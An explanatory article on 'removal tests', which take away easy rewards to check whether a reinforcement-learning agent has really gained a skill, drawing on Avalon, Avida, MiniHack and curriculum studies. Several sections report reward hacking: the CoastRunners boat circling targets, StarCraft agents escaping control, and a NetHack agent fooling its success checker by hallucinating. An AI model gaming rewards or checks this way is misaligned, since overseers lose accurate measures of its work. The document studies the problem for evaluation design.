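# Testing whether a learning agent has improved by removing its easy rewards

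## Why a rising reward does not show a new skill

A removal test checks whether a learning agent has acquired a particular skill. The tester removes the rewards that the agent can collect without the skill, runs the agent again, and measures what it still earns. Researchers need a test like this because a rising score, the usual evidence of improvement, can have several causes, and in some cases the agent has learned nothing.

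### Agents, rewards and policies

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. An *agent* is a system that acts in an environment and can change its behaviour through experience, such as a rat in a maze or a program that plays a video game. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts in and on, such as the maze, the game or a simulated forest. At each step, the agent observes something of the environment's state, takes an action, and may receive a *reward*, which for an artificial agent is a number. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which learning systems surprised their builders, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it.

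An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions. *Training* adjusts the policy, usually over a very large number of attempts, to increase the total reward. Each attempt, from a starting point to some end, is an *episode*, such as one game or one run through the maze. During training, developers save copies of the agent, called *checkpoints*, so that they can later run the agent from January and the agent from June side by side in the same environment.

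Training pushes the policy only towards more reward, so the designer's intentions affect it only through the reward. If the cleaning robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, the robot can earn a high reward by hiding things under the table, as Dharna and colleagues point out.

### Berries and deer

A hypothetical agent in a simulated forest earns 1 point for each berry it picks and 5 points for each deer it catches. Each episode lasts one simulated day. The agent earns 10 points per episode early in training and 30 some weeks later, and its developer wants to announce that the agent has learned to hunt.

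Hunting is the *target skill*, the ability the agent is claimed to have acquired. Berries are an *easy reward* because an agent can collect them without that skill. Even an untrained agent moving at random will pick a few. At least three things could have happened between the two measurements.

The agent may have improved at gathering berries rather than at the skill being tested. It may now walk straight from bush to bush and pick 30 berries, whereas it used to wander and pick 10.

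Or the berries have become plentiful. Someone updated the simulator, the bushes now carry three times as much fruit, and the agent does exactly what it always did. (This is *environment drift*, a change in the environment that alters scores whether or not the agent has changed.)

The developer may also be right. The agent could still be picking its 10 berries and now catching four deer as well, for a total reward of 10 + 20 = 30.

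The total does not distinguish these cases, and it is more ambiguous than the three cases suggest. With *b* berries and *d* deer the score is *b* + 5*d*, and seven combinations of whole numbers give 30, from thirty berries and no deer to six deer and no berries. The earlier score of 10 could come from ten berries, five berries and one deer, or two deer. So a rise from 10 to 30 between two days could have happened in 21 ways. In 15 of them the agent catches more deer than before, in three it catches the same number, and in three it catches fewer. An agent that used to catch two deer a day and now only gathers berries can produce the same pair of scores as one that learned to hunt from nothing.

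Averaging over more episodes, even a thousand, would make the reward figures of 10 and 30 more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of each total came from each source of reward.

### What happens when the berries are gone

The tester then removes the berries from the forest and leaves everything else unchanged. The tester loads the old and new checkpoints, freezes both (switches off their learning) so that neither can learn to hunt during the test, and runs them in the forest without berries.

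If the agent had only become faster at gathering berries, the new checkpoint should earn about as little as the old one once berries give no reward. If the agent had learned to hunt, the new checkpoint should still catch deer while the old one earns close to zero. If berries had only become more plentiful, the two checkpoints are effectively the same agent, so their scores should match no matter which rewards the tester removes.

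Testing in the berry-free forest can distinguish hunting from the other two explanations, but it can't distinguish those two from each other, because under either one the new checkpoint would have no advantage there. To tell them apart, we can run the old checkpoint in today's forest with the berries back in place. It should earn 30 if the forest has changed, and 10 if the agent has. We explain later how to calculate the gain from such results.

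A removal test is similar to ablation, a common practice in machine learning. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines *ablation* as removing a feature or component from a model, retraining the model without it, and checking whether performance gets significantly worse. A removal test takes something out of the environment instead and leaves the agent intact. In its basic form, it also involves no retraining. An agent that retrains in a forest without berries may well learn to hunt there, but that would be little evidence that it could hunt before.

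### Having a skill, using it, and being paid for it

A score records the reward an agent received from its environment, which is an imperfect measure of the agent's ability for two reasons.

An agent may have a skill and not use it. Suppose a one-point berry takes two minutes to find and a five-point deer takes twenty minutes to catch. Berries bring in 30 points an hour and deer only 15, so a well-trained agent will ignore the deer even if it can hunt. A developer who saw no catches in its episodes and concluded that it cannot hunt would be wrong. Removing the berries takes away the more rewarding option, but a frozen policy may keep searching for the missing bushes instead of hunting.

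Conversely, an agent can be rewarded without having the skill. If a deer stumbles into a pit next to the agent and the simulator credits a catch, the agent gets its 5 points without hunting. Something similar happened in early experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit on one side is a separate learning agent. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were going up and the team took this as a sign that training was on course. When they watched the agents play, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought the battle rather well, so the agents were rewarded for the program's skill.

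### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of an agent getting a high score without learning the intended skill. OpenAI had trained the agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game.

Most people who play CoastRunners think the goal is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect the racing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of learning systems on racing games.

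The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. According to OpenAI, its score was also higher than any boat can reach by completing the course normally. This second comparison is more damaging to the benchmark, because it means that even a flawless racer would have scored lower than this agent.

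DeepMind (2020) explains the mechanism through *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that the goal is easier to learn. These intermediate rewards can change which policy is best, and in CoastRunners the points for targets made circling the best policy. One family of shaping rewards, called potential-based shaping, avoids this problem. In its simplest form, every position has a fixed value, and the agent earns only the difference in value when it moves from one position to another. A boat that circles back to its starting point therefore earns nothing overall, whereas targets that reappear give it points on every lap.

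The layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably wouldn't have gone in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. (They call CoastRunners an Atari game, but according to the original post it ran on Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring agents.) If they are right, the same learning algorithm and scoring rule could have produced what looked like a competent racer just because the map was different.

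The agent received a high reward plainly without using any ability to finish the course, but that doesn't show it lacked the ability. The direct way to find out would have been to remove the three lagoon targets and run the same agent again, but the post reports no such run. We can only guess at the result, though the agent would probably have done badly because its training never rewarded finishing.

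### Why not just count the deer?

An obvious objection is that OpenAI could have recorded whether the boat finished, and the forest's developer could simply print the number of deer caught. Developers should record such results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, makes it a rule to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. A separate count would have shown at once that the boat wasn't finishing the race.

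A count still leaves both of the gaps described above. Zero deer may mean that the agent can't hunt or that berries give more reward. And the code that counts successes can be wrong, as happened in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. One of its standard tasks is to find a character called the Oracle, who is somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon, so reaching her requires fighting, planning and staying alive for a long time. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, which was unprecedented. Dharna and colleagues recount that when Klissarov's team examined the episodes, they found that the agent stayed on the first level, hunted for a yellow mold, and ate it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, during which every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Sooner or later a monster next to the agent would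 look like the Oracle, and the code that checked for success would accept it.

The measure here was the success rate on the task itself, rather than a loose proxy such as total points, and it still counted successes the agent got by doing something else. A run without the yellow molds would have prevented this and shown how often the agent could reach the real Oracle.

### Whether the pattern persists

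Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented and told first-hand by the researchers involved, and they conclude that the problem persists despite newer methods. Their examples run from the boat, through a 2021 NetHack competition where many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of making progress, to systems built on large language models. These models learn a great deal of human common sense from their training data, but Dharna and colleagues think this has mostly helped them find new absurd solutions rather than avoid them. For example, Klissarov's agent was trained with a reward derived from a language model's judgement of what progress in NetHack looks like, and it found the trick with the mold, which earlier methods on the same task had never found.

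A collection of striking anecdotes can't show how common reward hacking is, because its editors picked the cases for being striking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the results mixed on whether more capable models do it more often, but finds that the methods grow more sophisticated as the models improve. Researchers now measure the behaviour directly in language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) does so in eight settings, only three of which involve writing code.

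One case in the collection comes close to a removal test, though it wasn't intended as one. Peter Whidden was training an agent to play Pokémon Red, and to encourage exploration, he rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the starting room and went outdoors, but then got stuck in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing slightly new screens. When Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, the animations no longer earned rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This is good evidence that the rewards from the animations had kept it there. It is weaker evidence about what the agent could already do before the change, because Whidden changed the reward it was learning from, and it may have learned to explore afterwards.

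## Choosing which rewards to remove and how to remove them

"The agent has learned to hunt" is hard to test because almost any result is compatible with it. If the agent catches one deer in a hundred days, its developer and a critic can disagree about whether that was hunting or luck. So before running anything, the tester should write down a claim that could turn out to be false. For the forest, the claim might be that with learning switched off and no berries available, the June checkpoint catches at least two more deer a day than the January checkpoint, averaged over 200 simulated days. A catch counts only if the agent itself struck the deer, so a deer that stumbles into a pit is excluded.

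If the difference is 0.3 deer a day, the claim is false, even if 0.3 is a real improvement. The developer can then make a smaller claim, but should test it on new episodes.

Which rewards count as easy also depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about hunting, berries are easy rewards. If the claim is that the agent can now tell ripe berries from poisonous ones, the berries have to stay.

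### Finding the easy rewards

The tester first records every reward the agent receives and the event that produced it. Suppose the agent gets 10 berries and no deer a day in January, and 25 berries and one deer a day in June. Its daily total has risen from 10 points to 30, and 15 of the 20 extra points came from berries.

Without such a log, a reported average can be a reward that the agent hardly ever earns in a single episode. In *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards*, Guo, Choi and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a maze called Apple-Gold, which has two apples within easy reach and some gold that is much harder to find. One agent averaged a reward of 4. It found the gold only occasionally and earned about 8.5 in its best episodes, while an agent that took only the two apples earned 2.

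A log shows where the reward comes from, but not how much of it requires the skill. The tester can find out by running agents that almost certainly lack the skill and measuring how much reward they earn.

The simplest baseline is an agent that acts at random. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents trained to find the staircase to the next level of the dungeon succeeded in 50 to 80 percent of attempts, depending on the character they played. The game occasionally puts the staircase near the agent's starting point, so testing a random agent would show how often an agent can find it by luck.

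But a tester who looks only at which rewards a random agent gets can miss some easy ones. In one task in Avalon, a survival game for testing agents, the agent only has to grab food right in front of it and bring it to its head. The agent controls its head and hands through 21 separate numbers, so random movements rarely succeed. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) reports that one learning algorithm scored no better than random even on this task after 50 million steps of training on worlds of every difficulty. When it began with easier worlds, the same algorithm reached 72 percent of the human score.

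An untrained agent is slightly different from one that picks actions at random. A new neural network may happen to favour some actions, and an agent that keeps walking in one direction will probably come across more bushes than one that wanders near its starting point.

An early checkpoint is usually more informative than either, because it has already learned to collect the rewards that are quickest to learn. It may also have a little of the target skill, so the tester should watch some of its episodes before treating all the reward it collects as easy.

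Sometimes researchers can build an agent that cannot have the skill being tested. *Semantic HELM* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2023) compared agents that had a memory with one that had none, on six tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agents saw only part of their surroundings at a time, yet the one without memory could solve all six tasks. A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that an agent remembers anything.

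### Stepping stones, competitors and shortcuts

A *stepping-stone reward* is an easy reward that helps an agent learn a harder skill. For example, an agent might learn from gathering berries to recognise things at a distance and walk up to them, which it also needs to do with deer. The tester can remove the berries from the test, but removing them from training may prevent the agent from ever learning to hunt.

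Other easy rewards compete with the skill being tested. If gathering berries earns more points per hour than hunting deer, an agent that can hunt may gather berries instead and look like a worse hunter than it is.

A *shortcut* lets the agent earn the reward for the target skill by doing something else, as the NetHack agent did when it ate a mold instead of finding the Oracle. Shortcuts are harder to find in a log than other easy rewards because the log records them as successes. The tester has to record how the agent achieved each success, or watch a sample of the successes.

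One reward can belong in more than one of these categories. The berries may help the agent learn to get around in its first week but then keep it from hunting during the rest of its training.

### Why a capable agent may take the smaller reward

Most reinforcement learning algorithms give less weight to a reward the later it comes. For each step of delay, they multiply the reward by a *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1. A reward *r* that is *t* steps away therefore has a present value of γᵗ*r*.

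Suppose that an agent can take only one of two rewards, because taking either ends the episode. One is worth 1 and is five steps away. The other is worth 10 and is three hundred steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, their present values are:

- 1 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95
- 10 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49

An agent that can reach the larger reward still takes the smaller one, and its log contains no sign that it could have reached the larger one. It would choose the larger reward if that reward were at most 234 steps away, or if the discount factor were above about 0.992. With a discount factor of 0.999, the larger reward is worth 7.4 and the smaller one still about 1. So whether the agent displays the skill can depend on a setting of the training algorithm.

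*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) contains a small grid world of this type, with a reward of 2 in one corner and 20 in another. The best policy is to go to the closer reward when the discount factor is low, and to go to the 20 from anywhere on the grid when it is high.

This works only if the agent can collect just one of the rewards. If it could pick up the small reward, walk back and then go for the large one, it would earn about 0.95 + 0.44 = 1.39 in present value. It would therefore take both, and we could see from the log that it can reach the large one.

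Easy rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly can outweigh a much larger distant reward, even if each one is small. A reward of ε at every step, forever, has a present value of ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.01 per step has a present value of 1, about twice that of the distant reward of 10.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses the same formula to check that a distraction is too small to matter. In its experiments, agents received a tiny reward each time they returned to a tile they had already visited, and 1 for completing the task. Revisiting tiles forever was worth at most 0.156 in one task and 0.118 in another, so completing the task remained the better choice. The reward for completion also loses value with delay, but at the first task's discount factor of 0.995, it takes a delay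 of about 370 steps to reduce it to 0.156. A tester can make the same calculation for every easy reward in the log and start by removing those worth more than the target.

Apart from discounting, an agent may settle for a smaller reward because it hasn't learned to reach a larger one. In an experiment in *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019), one corridor had apples worth 0.05 each and another had a single reward of 1 at its far end. Going for the 1 was the best policy, but the standard agents did not reliably learn to reach it because the apples near the start distracted them. In a log, an agent that hasn't discovered the large reward looks the same as one that could reach it but prefers the apples.

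### MazeExplore

MiniHack, which Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *MiniHack the Planet*, introduced as a toolkit for building small tasks out of parts of NetHack, has a task that combines an easy reward with a harder one. In MazeExplore, the agent first has to get through a simple random maze to a staircase, which is worth 1. Beyond it lies another random maze, and at the end of that a room with apples. According to MiniHack's *MazeExplore* page, eating an apple is worth 0.5. The agent should eat the apples first and then return to the staircase, because in MiniHack reaching the staircase normally ends the episode. (Apple-Gold inspired the task, but there the apples were the easy reward.)

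We can use invented distances to work out when the apples are worth the trip. Suppose the staircase is 30 steps from the start, and an apple is 100 steps from the start and 70 from the staircase.

| Discount factor | Staircase only | One apple, then the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 1.30 |

Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 for their main baseline agent. Discounting would not explain why such an agent skipped the apples at distances like these. More likely, it had rarely or never found them.

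MazeExplore also comes in versions where the agent can see the layout of both mazes, but the apples stay hidden until it reaches the last room. An agent that collects the apples only in these versions can follow a long route but has trouble exploring. The tester should therefore decide whether "can get the apples" refers to following a long route or to exploring.

The staircase is awkward to remove. If the tester deletes it, an agent that has eaten the apples has no way to finish. If the tester makes it worth nothing, a frozen agent that used to head straight for it will do so again and end the episode with a score of zero, whatever the agent could have done in the second maze. MiniHack has a component that counts events only in a fixed order, so the tester could make the staircase count, and end the episode, only after the agent has eaten the apples, but the agent might still walk to the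 staircase and stay there. Moving the staircase into the apple room avoids these problems, because the agent can't reach it without getting through the second maze.

### Deleting, blocking, zeroing and closing

In the example in MiniHack's *Creating New Environments*, one line of code puts an apple in the level and another sets the reward for eating it. A tester can therefore remove the apple's reward by deleting the apple, or by leaving it in place and setting its reward to zero. These two edits can give opposite results with a frozen agent.

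Suppose the forest agent's policy amounts to picking berries whenever it sees any and otherwise following the nearest deer. If the tester deletes the berries, the agent follows the deer and catches some. If the tester leaves the berries in place but makes them worthless, the agent picks them all day and earns nothing, and the tester wrongly concludes that it can't hunt.

This happens because a policy chooses actions based on what the agent observes, which usually doesn't include the reward. Once the tester has switched learning off, changing the reward changes the score but not the behaviour. Setting the berries' reward to zero therefore gives the same result as subtracting the berry points from the original log. If that log already records income by source, the new run adds no information.

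One exception is Avalon, where the agent's observations include the energy it has just gained from eating, so food without energy would at least look different to it. Zeroing also makes sense if the agent is still learning, because it can find out that the zeroed objects are worthless and leave them alone. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), which examined how distracting rewards affect learning, includes a version of its tasks where apples give no reward but still disappear when the agent touches them.

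For a frozen agent, deleting the object is usually better, although it can have side effects. If the berries also keep the agent from starving, it may die without them before it catches anything. The tester can prevent this by giving it energy in some other way. A forest without berries may also be so unfamiliar that the agent behaves oddly for reasons unrelated to hunting.

Putting the reward behind an obstacle changes less of the world. If the berries grow on top of a cliff, they become a reward for climbing. This works well when the obstacle requires only the target skill. If the obstacle is a fence that no agent can cross, the berries are still visible, and our frozen agent might keep walking into the fence.

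A shortcut needs separate treatment because the tester wants to keep the reward and remove only the wrong way of getting it. For the NetHack agent, the tester could correct the code that checks for the Oracle so that a hallucinated Oracle no longer counts. The score would then be accurate, but a frozen agent would keep eating molds, just as the forest agent keeps picking berries, unless the tester also removed the molds from the level.

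Whichever method the tester uses, it is worth checking afterwards that the random agent and the early checkpoint earn close to nothing. It is also worth checking that someone known to have the skill, such as a human player, can still earn the reward. If they can't, an agent's score of zero may only mean that the test is impossible.

### Avalon

Avalon applies the obstacle method to a whole benchmark. Albrecht and colleagues built it as a three-dimensional game in which the player has to survive on an island by finding food. All 20 tasks use the same reward, which is the change in the agent's energy. Energy rises only when the agent eats, and most food adds 1. It falls when a predator attacks the agent or the agent drops too far. During training there are also tiny penalties for moving and for taking time.

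Since the reward rule never changes, the tasks differ only in their worlds. A separate program for each task generates an island where the agent usually needs a particular skill to reach the food. In the climbing task, food appears only where the agent must climb to reach it. Sixteen basic tasks each have one item of food and at most one obstacle, such as a chasm to jump, a locked door or a ledge too high to reach without stacking stones. The other four tasks are compositional, combining several of these skills in one world.

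The hunting task is very close to our forest without berries. Its worlds contain prey but no fruit, and the agent has to kill the prey with a rock or a stick before it can eat. The animals include deer, which take more than one hit to kill.

Albrecht and colleagues recorded about 215 hours of play by 32 people in virtual reality to compare with the agents' play. At least five people played each of the 1,000 test worlds, 50 for each task. Agents are scored on a scale where 0 is the level of random play and 1 is that of the average human. The human play was also used to check for impossible worlds. After the first round, nobody had succeeded in 26 worlds. Further attempts succeeded in 20 of them, and Albrecht and colleagues replaced the other six, although only one turned out to be impossible.

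They trained three well-known learning algorithms, PPO, DreamerV2 and IMPALA, on the 16 basic tasks and tested them on all 20. The first three columns of scores are for 50 million steps of training and the last is for 500 million.

| Task | How the agent gets food | PPO | DreamerV2 | IMPALA | IMPALA, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | Takes it from in front of itself | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
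| Climb | Climbs a cliff | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Hunt | Kills prey with a rock or stick | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Throw | Kills prey with a thrown rock | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All 16 basic tasks | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| All 4 compositional tasks | | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The IMPALA agent came fairly close to people at eating food in front of it but was far worse at hunting. If every world had contained both fruit and prey within reach, a single total score could have hidden that difference. Albrecht and colleagues compared agents with people, not with earlier versions of the same agents, but a developer could use the same hunting worlds as a removal test by running two checkpoints in them.

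Some of the food is easier to reach than the task names suggest. Albrecht and colleagues noticed that agents had learned to open doors by jumping while holding the latch, instead of lifting it as intended. In the easiest stacking worlds the stones are already in place, and in some of the easy bridge worlds a log already lies across the chasm. The test worlds cover the whole range of difficulty, with a fifth of them at the maximum. So IMPALA's score of 0.13 on stacking might come largely from worlds where it had nothing to stack. Scores broken down by difficulty would show whether it does.

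These figures describe the algorithms of 2022, not what agents can do now. Few later results on the benchmark are available. In 2023, Paischer and colleagues trained five agents for 10 million steps and got average scores between 0.14 and 0.17. The best two did not beat a PPO agent without memory by a statistically significant margin, and with 50 million steps the agent without memory matched the published scores of agents with memory. Avalon, like the MiniGrid tasks, apparently doesn't need memory. On its page about the benchmark, *Avalon* (2022, last updated in June 2026), the developer, Imbue, describes well-tuned PPO as reasonable on the more basic tasks and most algorithms as still struggling with the compositional ones, but gives no new scores. Imbue has since turned to agents that work in text-based environments such as code editors and browsers, and it doesn't expect to add many significant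 features to Avalon.

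## Removing rewards after training and removing them during training

After removing the berries from the forest, the tester has to decide whether the agents may learn there. This leads to three experiments, which are easy to confuse because they all end with the tester counting deer in a forest without berries.

A *frozen test* is the removal test in its basic form, with learning switched off. It shows whether the agent can hunt now.

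In an *adaptation test*, the trained agent keeps learning for a short period, say 500 simulated days, and a new, untrained agent gets the same amount of time. Comparing the two shows whether the earlier training gave the first agent a head start. The tester should set the length of the period beforehand, because with enough practice both agents may learn to hunt, hiding the head start.

*Training from scratch* means training a new agent in the forest without berries for as long as the original agent trained with them. This shows whether an agent needs the berries to learn to hunt.

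| Experiment | Agents in the forest | Learning | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen test | Trained checkpoint | Off | Can it hunt now? |
| Adaptation test | Trained checkpoint and new agent | On, briefly | Does it learn to hunt faster than a new agent? |
| Training from scratch | New agent | On, for a full training run | Can an agent learn to hunt without berries? |

The answers can differ. Suppose the June checkpoint catches nothing in the frozen test but three deer a day after 500 days of practice, when the new agent still catches none. The checkpoint couldn't hunt, but it had learned something that helps, perhaps how to walk up to a distant object. Or suppose it catches three deer a day in the frozen test, while an agent trained from scratch never catches any. Then the berries were a stepping stone, and the June checkpoint can hunt without them. (A trained agent can also adapt more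 slowly than a new one, if its policy has become so fixed that it rarely does anything but look for bushes.)

An adaptation test can detect traces of ability that a frozen test would miss. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) prepared three versions of the same small language model that produced a particular film quotation at different rates. They then trained each version, rewarding only the exact quotation.

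| Version of the model | Produces the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the quotation beforehand | 14% | 98.7% |
| Unmodified | 0.48% | 10% |
| Taught to avoid it | 0% | 0% |

In a frozen test with 50 attempts, the unmodified model would have no successes about 79 percent of the time, and in those cases the tester would see no difference between it and the version that never produces the quotation. Training reveals the difference because the learning algorithm can reinforce even a rare success.

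### Evolving a hard function in Avida

The clearest case of training from scratch without easy rewards comes from evolution. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a software platform where small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Individual programs don't learn, but the population changes because programs that obtain more energy run faster and leave more copies.

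Each program, or digital organism, has a genome made of instructions from a set of 26. Lenski and colleagues started every population with 3,600 copies of an ancestor they had written by hand. This ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 that let it copy itself efficiently and 35 that did nothing. Copying introduced an average of 0.225 errors per copy of the ancestor.

An organism could earn extra energy by performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU, short for "equals", which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, 1100 and 1010 produce 1001. An organism earned the reward only if all 32 positions were right.

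Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, is a logic operation, so an organism has to build every function out of nands and instructions that move data. Lenski and colleagues set the reward at 2ⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of nands the function needs.

| Functions | Nands needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
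| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The factors multiply, and an organism can collect each only once in its life. An organism therefore couldn't keep earning rewards by repeating NOT, as the boat in CoastRunners did by staying in its lagoon. EQU was worth a further factor of 32 no matter how many other functions the organism performed. The simpler functions could still hinder the evolution of EQU, since a mutation that produced EQU might break one of them. But under this reward scheme they had little chance to compete with EQU and could easily serve as stepping stones to it.

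Each population evolved for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of the ancestor. Lenski and colleagues varied only which functions earned energy.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations came from 36 environments, one for each way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no single simpler function or pair of them was necessary. The drop from 46 to 34 percent may be due to chance (p = 0.076).

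Chance is very unlikely to explain the zero. If rewarding all nine functions and rewarding EQU alone had been equally good for evolving EQU, a split as uneven as 23 and 0 would come up about four times in a billion. The populations rewarded only for EQU also had more opportunities to evolve it. They tried about 21 million genomes on average, against 12 million for the others, because they tended to keep short genomes and reproduce quickly. Fifty failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 percent per run, so the result doesn't prove that EQU can never evolve when it alone is rewarded.

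### Thirty-five instructions

Lenski and colleagues also analyzed the first organism to perform EQU in one of the 23 successful populations. They replaced each of its 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing and checked which functions the organism lost. This experiment, called a knockout analysis, ablates the organism rather than its environment.

Thirty-five of the 60 instructions were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The organism differed by a single mutation from its parent, which could not perform EQU. But 27 of the 35 instructions had not been in the ancestor, and 26 of those were present before any organism in the lineage had performed EQU. The rewards for simpler functions explain how so many of these instructions could accumulate. While an instruction helped to perform XOR or OR, organisms that lost it obtained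 less energy, so selection preserved it. In the environment that rewarded only EQU, the same instruction would have brought no benefit until the other 34 were present.

One step before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, an easier task that was also rewarded, and cut its fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU, so in this genome EQU depended on the mutation that had removed the easier reward.

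A knockout analysis can undercount the instructions a function uses if part of the genome is redundant, because other instructions can do the job of the one removed. This happened when the researchers repeated the analysis on the other successful populations. One organism appeared to need only 17 instructions for EQU, although the shortest program the researchers could write themselves had 19.

Rewards in training can be redundant in the same way. Lenski and colleagues could remove any one or two of the eight simpler rewards without much effect, but when they removed all eight, EQU never evolved. Similarly, an agent trained without berries and another trained without mushrooms might both learn to hunt, while an agent trained without either could fail to. A developer who trained only the first two agents might wrongly conclude that easy rewards play no part in learning.

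### What the fifty failures leave open

Suppose someone copied the first organism that performed EQU into the environment where only EQU earned energy, and switched off mutation. Lenski and colleagues report no such run, but the organism would almost certainly perform EQU and receive the 32-fold energy reward, even though 50 populations had failed to evolve the function in that environment. The organism executes the same instructions in any environment, and the reward affects only how much energy it gets for the result.

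The frozen test and training from scratch would thus give opposite results, and both would be right. The 50 failures show that populations in this experiment needed some of the simpler rewards to evolve EQU, not that organisms which evolved with those rewards relied on the simpler functions and couldn't perform EQU.

In the forest, too, training a new agent without berries doesn't test the June checkpoint. If the new agent never catches a deer, that doesn't show that the June checkpoint was only good at picking berries. Nor would a new agent that learns to hunt show that the June checkpoint can, because the June checkpoint may have spent its whole training picking berries.

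### From populations to a single learner

The percentages from Avida probably don't apply outside it. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the study, the biologists Barton and Zuidema (2003) point out that its mutation rate per instruction was quite high. This made it fairly common for a harmful mutation to be followed by a second that turned it into an advantage, which they consider unlikely in most real organisms. The digital organisms also reproduced asexually, so a harmful mutation could spread along with a useful one in the same genome.

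A learning agent differs even more. It has one policy, while an Avida population has thousands of variants competing at once. Its training algorithm adjusts that policy in response to reward instead of relying on chance copying errors. The agent may also start with knowledge from earlier training or receive a bonus for exploring. Any of these could let it reach a hard reward that a population would miss.

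The reason for the zero does carry over: a reward that an agent never earns can't favour one way of behaving over another. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, show this in a small language model. Their training method samples five answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the average of the five. It then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all five answers fail, every reward and the average are 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.

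The model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one of its branches. The hard networks had ten branches of ten points each. The model solved none of them at the start, and still solved none after training on hard networks alone for at most a day or 1,000 rounds. When Prakash and Buvanesh used easier networks, with five branches of five points each, for half the training examples, the model learned to solve about 85 percent of the hard ones.

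In the same study, a model trained only on the easier networks solved about 65 percent of the hard ones, while training on the hard ones from the start gave 0 percent. The Avida experiment could only suggest these two results.

Not every easy task helped. With two-branch networks in the mixture, the model often explored only two branches before it answered, which is enough when there are only two. With branches two points long, it could find the answer in the list of connections without searching. In both cases it learned the easy half of the examples and still failed the hard half. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all the kinds of network, the model again learned the hard task, so a developer who can't tell in advance which easy task will help may benefit from including several. The evidence comes from one model and one family of puzzles, and they leave open whether the result extends to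 mathematics or programming.

### Easy deer and partial credit

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a hunting task very close to ours. In a small grid world, the agent had to pick up an axe and catch a deer, and it earned a reward only for completing the task. The deer in the original world moved away from the agent. For some agents, the researchers also put docile deer in the training world, which walked towards the agent. As the agent ate these, only the difficult ones remained.

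The researchers then tested all the agents in the original world, where every deer ran away. Those that had trained with docile deer did better than those that had trained without them. Varying the training while keeping the test the same is the right way to find out whether an easy reward helps agents learn to get harder ones. If the researchers had tested each agent in the world it trained in, the first group could have scored higher just by eating docile deer.

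Agents in this study lived one long life without being returned to a starting position, and many of those trained in the original world got stuck in corners and rarely earned anything. Adding easy deer helped, but so did resetting the agents from time to time or making the world change at random, for instance by having deer wander. So when an agent fails without easy rewards, the cause may be something else about its training that the easy rewards happened to make up for.

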